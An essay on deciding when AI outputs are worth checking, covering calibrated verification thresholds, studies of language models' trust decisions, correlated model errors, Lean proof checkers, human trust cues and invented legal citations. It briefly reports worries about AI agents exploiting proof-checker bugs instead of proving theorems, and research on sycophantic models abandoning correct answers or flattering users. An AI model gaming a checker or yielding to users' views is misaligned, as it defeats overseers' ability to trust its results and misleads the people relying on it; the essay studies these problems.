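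They prove that if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the chance that the response is right, the best policy is to reject responses below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one, and send the rest to the strong check. Suppose the strong check costs $15, accepting a wrong response costs $300, and rejecting a right one costs $60. Accepting is cheapest when the score is above 95%, and rejecting when it is below 25%. The upper threshold follows the importer's rule, since 1 − 15/300 = 95%. As the strong check gets more expensive, the thresholds move closer together. At $50 they meet at about 83%, and the strong check is no longer worth buying.

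The average cost of the best policy is

*V* = E[min{1, (*λ*₁/*α*₀)(1 − *W*), (*λ*₂/*α*₁)*W*}],

where *W* is the score, *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the shares of wrong and right responses, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the weights given to wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The three terms are the costs of checking, accepting and rejecting, with one strong check as the unit. In the dollar example, *λ*₁/*α*₀ is 20, because accepting a wrong response costs as much as 20 checks, and *λ*₂/*α*₁ is 4.

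The formula shows why a weak check needs two properties, which Kiyani and colleagues call calibration and sharpness. A sharp check often gives scores near 0 or 1. Here are three weak checks with those costs, for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Weak check | What the system does | Average cost, in strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Says "60%" every time | Sends everything to the strong check | 1.00 |
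| Says "98%" for three-fifths of responses and "3%" for the rest, correctly | Accepts the first group, rejects the second | 0.29 |
| Says the same, but the true figures are 85% and 22.5% | Accepts the first group, rejects the second | 2.16 |

The first check is useless even though it is calibrated. The third is sharp but overconfident, and following it costs more than twice as much as sending every response to the strong check.

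Real scores are rarely perfectly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also provide an algorithm that doesn't require them to be. It adjusts the two thresholds as results from the strong check come in. Suppose the user will tolerate accepting 15% of the wrong responses. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong response, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.85 of a step if the response scored above it, or lowers it by 0.15 of a step if the response scored below. These movements cancel out when 15% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for right responses.

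The algorithm also sends a few high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the strong check at random. Otherwise it might start accepting nearly every response and never detect that many were wrong. Because it checks only a few of these responses, it makes a correspondingly larger adjustment for each one.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, any model and any weak check. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong responses that the system accepts is at most the target plus

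(1 + 2*η*/*q*)/(*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*),

where *N* is the number of wrong responses so far, *η* is the step size and *q* is the lowest rate of random checking. This margin shrinks slowly. With δ = 5% and a tenth of the confident cases sent for checking, it is still more than 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses, and about 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, error rates settled near their 15% targets, so the algorithm did much better than the guarantee requires. But the guarantee covers only the average over all questions, and the system could meet its target while accepting every wrong answer about premature babies.

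The table shows how accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles changed with the amount of strong checking. The model proposed one digit at a time.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

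With 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many Sudoku puzzles. Savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8. The model failed to solve most of the Sudoku puzzles even with a strong check at every step, because rejecting a wrong digit doesn't supply the right one.

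### Paying to test a partner

Language models now face such choices when they share work with people or other models. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated tasks with partners who sometimes fail. Each task had three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or take over. The instructions stated the odds and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

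In 74 of the tasks, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, knowing that one of the two might later be replaced. Testing was worth the price in 42 of these tasks. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that didn't regularly buy unnecessary tests. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

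In one task, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought it. Gemini, one of the six, got a good result and then made the best possible choices for the rest of the task, so anyone who judged it by the outcome would have missed the waste.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of the 42 tasks. Models also missed chances to learn about a partner from ordinary work. In a route-planning task, reserving two advisers' routes was slightly cheaper at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which improved later decisions and reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 tasks of this kind, Sol chose the more informative option every time,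 Sonnet once and Haiku never. Seven of these tasks could be compared with a similar choice in which the information came from a paid audit, and Sonnet bought the audit all seven times.

Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 tasks, so language models can solve the problem. But the instructions gave all seven models the odds and the costs, an advantage the importer lacks. Better information about a partner's reliability didn't always help. When the researchers supplied exact probabilities in 24 of the tasks, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

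### Checks that repeat the error

If the broker looks up codes in the same out-of-date table that the model learned from, he will approve most of its mistakes. The rule depends on the share of *this model's* errors that he catches, which may be very small even if he is right 99% of the time in general.

The easiest check is to ask the model again, but a model often repeats its mistakes. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, a user who looked up every answer that changed when the model was asked three more times would have caught at most 56% of DeepSeek's errors and 75% of Sonnet's. Averaging the model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers was not reliably better than using the stated confidence alone.

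Asking many more times doesn't solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a standard formula to explain why. If each of *N* answers is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the share of right answers is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between any two answers is *ρ*, *N* answers are worth only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten answers are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about 3.3.

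The same limit applies to a second check. Suppose the importer's model is right 90% of the time, and a first check catches half its errors, leaving 5% of its answers wrong. With a $1,000 fine, a second check that catches half of the remaining errors saves $25 on average, so it is worth paying $15 for. But if the second check tends to miss the same errors as the first, and catches only a tenth of those remaining, it saves $5 on average.

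Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they often still share many. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one to believe.

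*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared models with human judgments about how pairs of sentences relate. In one set of questions, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such cases would be far below one. The models may share a flaw, but some questions are hard for everyone, and some of the human answers may be wrong. Either way, paying for a 33rd model's opinion would probably add little.

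Votes work better where wrong answers tend to differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on every test it used, agreement among different models was the best way to choose among several proposed answers. Agreement can't remove errors that the models share, and the study estimates that these set a minimum error rate of close to zero for competition mathematics, 3% for graduate-level science, and 14% for a test with ten options per question. There are countless ways to get a wrong number in mathematics, so two models that both arrive at 7,381 have probably both solved the problem. Agreement on option C is weaker evidence, because both models may have been misled in the same way.

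A checker can also examine the argument for an answer instead of producing a second answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend its answer with three to five separate claims while another model challenged the weakest claim. They counted an answer as reliable if the challenger accepted it and the first model never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Haiku 4.5 challenging, 77% of answers to hard science questions passed, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points higher than for the answers that failed. With a pair of GPT-5.4 models, 43% of answers passed, and 97.6% of those were right.

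Both pairs came from a single developer, so a checker from the same family can still be useful if it has a different job. It also has to be good enough at that job. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, some weaker pairs accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics and software, a program can sometimes check every step of an argument. The best-known early dispute about relying on a computer in this way concerned the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer work through them for about 1,200 hours, a calculation nobody could check by hand.

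The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A mathematician can go through a traditional proof and see for herself that it works. Part of Appel and Haken's argument rested on evidence that a machine had run correctly, which made it more like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague called Simon, so gifted that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that citing a computer had the same form, though people have better grounds for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on Simon.

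Paul Teller replied that mathematicians survey a proof to check whether it is one, so a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Whichever definition of proof is right, Tymoczko was correct that the reader now relies on something other than her own understanding. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof, including the computer's part, that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. Readers could then rely on the checker, which many people had tested on other mathematics, instead of on programs written for this one problem.

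The most popular such system among mathematicians is now Lean, a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs precisely. Writing a proof in Lean used to be very laborious. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow Taylor's instructions. Under the rule, when a check takes less work or money, it is worth making for more answers. If the importer's broker cut his price from $15 to $1.50, her threshold would rise from 98.5% to 99.85%.

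Readers of a Lean proof also don't need Simon to be honest, careful or even comprehensible, because they can run his proof through the checker. They rely instead on the checker, and on the formal statement being the one they wanted him to prove.

### Relying on the checker

Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, and a bug in the kernel might let a false theorem through. AI systems found several such bugs in 2026. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has seen this only from agents told to try it.

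One remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. De Moura, who created Lean, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that it now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent if set theory is. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

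The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so con-leche could be unsound only if that particular proof happened to trigger a bug in the kernel. This makes the check less circular than it looks. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a fault, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, whose tools are very unlikely to have the same fault. These precautions take little time, since con-leche can check all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

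### Relying on the statement

No kernel can check whether a theorem means what its author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily the intended and actual meanings can differ, using a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

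That mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody could prove the resulting statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because a checker would still accept the proof. For example, the statement that every prime number divisible by 10 is a perfect square is true only because there are no such primes.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics papers shows why checking matters. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 papers on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

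About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This fits the idea that checking catches such errors, but the three withdrawals stem from a single mistake, which is too little evidence to compare the two groups. Having Lean code also doesn't mean that a paper's main result has been proved in Lean. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of a 1960 conjecture about multiplicity in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Xena had no reason to think that the remaining theorems would fail a proper comparison with their code, but in many cases nobody had made one yet.

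The comparison can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand the statement, and when Xena wrote, nobody was known to have checked them all carefully. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. Mathematicians already accept the theorem, and most slips in the definitions would presumably have made the formal statement false and so impossible to prove. A proof is weaker evidence that a new result has been stated correctly, because the intended theorem may be false and the model may have found a proof only because the formal version is weaker.

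### What is left for a person to read

Proofs about software have the same limits. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that years of testing had missed. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof instead covers every input up to a stated size.

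According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to 239 specific entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. It doesn't show that the output is right, so a calculator that answered "7" to every sum would pass.

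Stronger properties require longer specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the code behind the messaging app Signal protects its users' messages in several specific ways. Google DeepMind's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the Lean kernel checked. The proofs rest on a specification of about 26,000 lines, which is long to read but only 0.4% of the total. It describes the processor and states what security means. The kernel can't check whether the specification is correct, and people helped to write it and had to approve it.

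Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the examples support their conclusion.

| Result | What the checker settles | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A new theorem with Lean code | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement is the one in the paper |
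| Classification of finite simple groups | The same | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Signal's security | The code has the stated properties | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description |
| 123 software libraries | No crashes on inputs under 64 MB | Whether the modelled machine matches real ones, and whether the output is right |

Under the importer's rule, a proof checker has a *d* close to 1 for errors in the proof and exactly 0 for errors in the statement. Running it again, or running five kernels instead of one, won't catch errors in the statement. Someone who has already run the checker should therefore spend any remaining time checking the definitions.

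Most everyday questions have no formal statement that a program can check. A program can verify that 15 mg per kilogram comes to 18 mg for a baby who weighs 1.2 kg, but somebody still has to weigh the baby and look up the dose to confirm that those figures are right.

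## How people decide whether to check

People usually go by who is speaking and how the answer sounds, and they look further if something seems wrong. Few estimate the chance of an error and weigh it against the time or money a check would take. The importer may skip the broker because the model named a code immediately and gave a clear reason for it. That is sensible if codes given with clear reasons tend to be correct.

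### Vigilance

In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which would harm them if they had no defence against mistakes and lies. This vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't expect to collide but still pay some attention to those around them, and more to anyone walking carelessly.

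A listener can judge a claim by whether it fits what he already thinks, or by whether the speaker seems competent and honest. Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a bigger problem than incompetence, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. Listeners can't see competence or honesty directly, so they use cues such as past accuracy, confidence, fluency and apparent motive.

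Children as young as three use some of these cues. In experiments that Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris published in 2004, three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The two adults then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Children who had noticed which adult made the mistakes tended to use the other adult's word. In a 2007 follow-up, some of the adults were right most of the time but not always. Four-year-olds favoured whoever had made fewer mistakes, but three-year-olds did so only if one of the adults had made none.

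Young children also consider a speaker's motives when deciding whom to believe. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a benevolent speaker over a malevolent one. Children did not understand that what a liar told them was false until they were about four.

### Believing by default

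The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that understanding a claim involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He traced this view to Spinoza. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about invented words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. Interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but not more likely to remember true statements as false.

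People are also poor at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of the experiments found that people classified 54% of statements correctly. They were right about 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Timothy Levine attributes this to people presuming honesty until something makes them suspicious. He thinks the presumption is reasonable because most of what people say is honest.

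Small children seem especially inclined to trust speech. In a 2010 study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Children who saw her mark the wrong place with an arrow soon learned to look in the other one, but those who heard her name the wrong place kept believing her.

However, nobody has any prior opinion about monishnas, and Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that distraction had no such effect when the statements were about things people already knew. Similarly, participants in most lie-detection experiments judge strangers whose records and motives they know nothing about, so they lack most of what Sperber and colleagues think people rely on. The two views are therefore closer than they look. People can quickly reject a claim that conflicts with something they know, and they mostly accept claims that don't.

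That is a problem for users of language models, because people usually ask about things they don't know. They then have to judge from how an answer sounds whether it might be wrong.

### Fluency and detail

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours on a white background. People were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read, although the colour had no bearing on whether it was true. Fluent writing, however, is a fair guide to what a person knows, because somebody who can produce three clear paragraphs on the taxation of trusts has probably studied it. Detail also persuades people. Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found in the 1980s that mock jurors gave more credit to a witness who remembered trivial details.

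Suppose that 80% of people who know a subject could write those three paragraphs, but only 20% of people who don't. Reading them multiplies the odds that the writer knows the subject by 80/20 = 4, so a reader who began at even odds should now be 80% sure. A language model can write them about equally well whether its answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reader should be about as sure as before. The model may still be right nearly every time, but the reader can't tell from its prose when it is wrong.

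*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) cites a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew between formal competence, which is command of the rules of language, and functional competence, which is using language in the world. They thought the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence but failed at functional competence. Models have become far better at using language in the world since then. But people usually become vague or change the subject when they reach the limits of their knowledge, while a model's sentences can stay just as precise.

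### What users make of a model's confidence

Confidence is a useful cue in people partly because they lose credibility when they are confidently wrong. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But when both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, the jurors preferred the one who had been unsure of it. Listeners can make this correction only if they find out about the mistake, and someone who never checks a model's answers seldom will.

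In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. Across two experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The participants saw only the model's words. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true.

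The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for the first experiment, in which the models explained their answers in their usual way.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That finding is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the set and PaLM2 on 50%, so participants who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in it.

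In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their internal confidence. These phrases strongly affected people's estimates, and so did length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. People trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

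Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can check another source.

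These models are old, and newer ones can express confidence much better, as Meyer and colleagues found when they asked two 2026 models for a percentage. But the user has to ask for one, and long explanations probably still impress readers just as much.

### Getting people to check

In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person warnings such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal warnings such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The warnings reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) but did not eliminate it.

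In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and can use a source to check the answer.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait, or click to see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and people who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most. But people liked the designs less, which gives a company that wants satisfied users a reason not to adopt them.

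More doubt doesn't always help, because people also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with only their usual resources scored 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the first group, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a tool that outperformed them. People may rely too little on a machine partly because they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Their reaction was a little like that of the three-year-olds, who favoured an adult only if she had made no mistakes.

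A good display should therefore make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. An "AI can make mistakes" banner under every answer can't do that because, like a source that always gives its confidence as 60%, it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist are the best-documented example of people failing to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, complete with quotations and citations. When the other side couldn't find the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The fake decisions had the kind of detail that people take as a sign of reliability, and when the lawyers tried to check them, they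 went back to ChatGPT.

That summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database in which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists legal decisions of this kind. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The database had 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

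The total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though he may later find more decisions from those weeks. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

The number of cases in such a database is roughly

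*A* × *h* × *m* × *w*,

where *A* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *h* is the share of drafts with an invented citation, *m* is the share of those that the filer fails to catch, and *w* is the share of the remainder that a court notices and writes about. Filings that someone checked and corrected are missing from the count, and so are those that fooled everybody. *A* has probably grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. At least one of the other three numbers has therefore probably fallen. Better models would lower *h*, but more careful lawyers would lower *m*, and judges who had tired of writing about the problem would lower *w*.

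The count does show that the mistake still happens, and that legal training doesn't prevent it. As Hicks notes, most but not all of the cases involve people representing themselves. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight filings. She thought the citations had already been checked, because she believed that her AI tool was connected to a legal database and checked its own citations.

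Scientific papers offer a better way to measure the problem, because researchers can look up every reference, including those nobody questioned. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The 111 million references cover more than one year, so these figures don't give a rate for 2025. But the audit shows that many invented references get past authors, editors and reviewers, while a list of court decisions can't show how many get past judges.

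### Weaknesses that fade and grow

A reader who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent references may now be looking for the wrong mistake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study published on 2 November, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It fitted a trend for each finding to see how much of the original effect remained by September 2026, and called the finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

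| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; false statements about specialised subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference; judges that prefer their own output |

In the 2023 study that Queen and Zou repeated, 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. The sample consists of weaknesses famous enough to be widely cited, which developers presumably also worked hardest to fix, so it is less informative about weaknesses that nobody has written about.

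These changes affect the value of each cue differently. Evidence of past accuracy goes out of date, whether it comes from a user's own experience or from published research. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 studies and similar records, including one whose models were about 639 days old. A user who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer in 2023 is judging chatbots by a system that hardly anyone uses now.

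Looking up references used to be an excellent test. If 55% of a model's references were fake, checking two of them would expose at least one fake about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²). With a model that almost never invents references, a reader who checks two will nearly always find that both are real, but still won't know whether they support the claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer's AI-revised brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cited cases in place. Someone had to read the cited cases to find the problem, because confirming that they existed would not have revealed it.

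Challenging a speaker is another traditional test, since a person who is bluffing may back down. It works only if the speaker gives up weak answers more readily than strong ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. When a user objected and named an alternative, most versions trained beyond basic text prediction gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Queen and Zou found that caving in has largely disappeared from newer models, but they note that it may remain strong in some of them. If a model still caves in, its apology is not evidence of whether its first answer was right.

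Agreement may be the cue that has lost the most reliability. People more readily believe what fits their opinions, and since they tend to overrate their own knowledge, they are likely to overrate agreement too. Agreement between two independent judges is still evidence that they are right. The radiologist and the program that read the same 1,000 scans agreed on 770, and their shared verdict was right 99% of the time. If the radiologist tells the program her opinion first, and it adopts her view in half of the cases in which it would have disagreed, they agree on 885 scans, but their shared verdict is right only 88% of the time.

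Queen and Zou's finding is about praise, so it doesn't show that newer models would give in like this when reading a scan. It matters most where there is no answer to look up, such as whether a business plan or an essay is any good. The user also won't see a motive that would make her suspicious. People have learned to look for what a speaker stands to gain, as when a mechanic recommends new brakes, but a chatbot makes no money by praising her essay. If training has rewarded it for pleasing people, the resulting errors will be in her favour. She can get a more useful opinion by hiding her own, for example by asking it to judge the essay without saying who wrote it.
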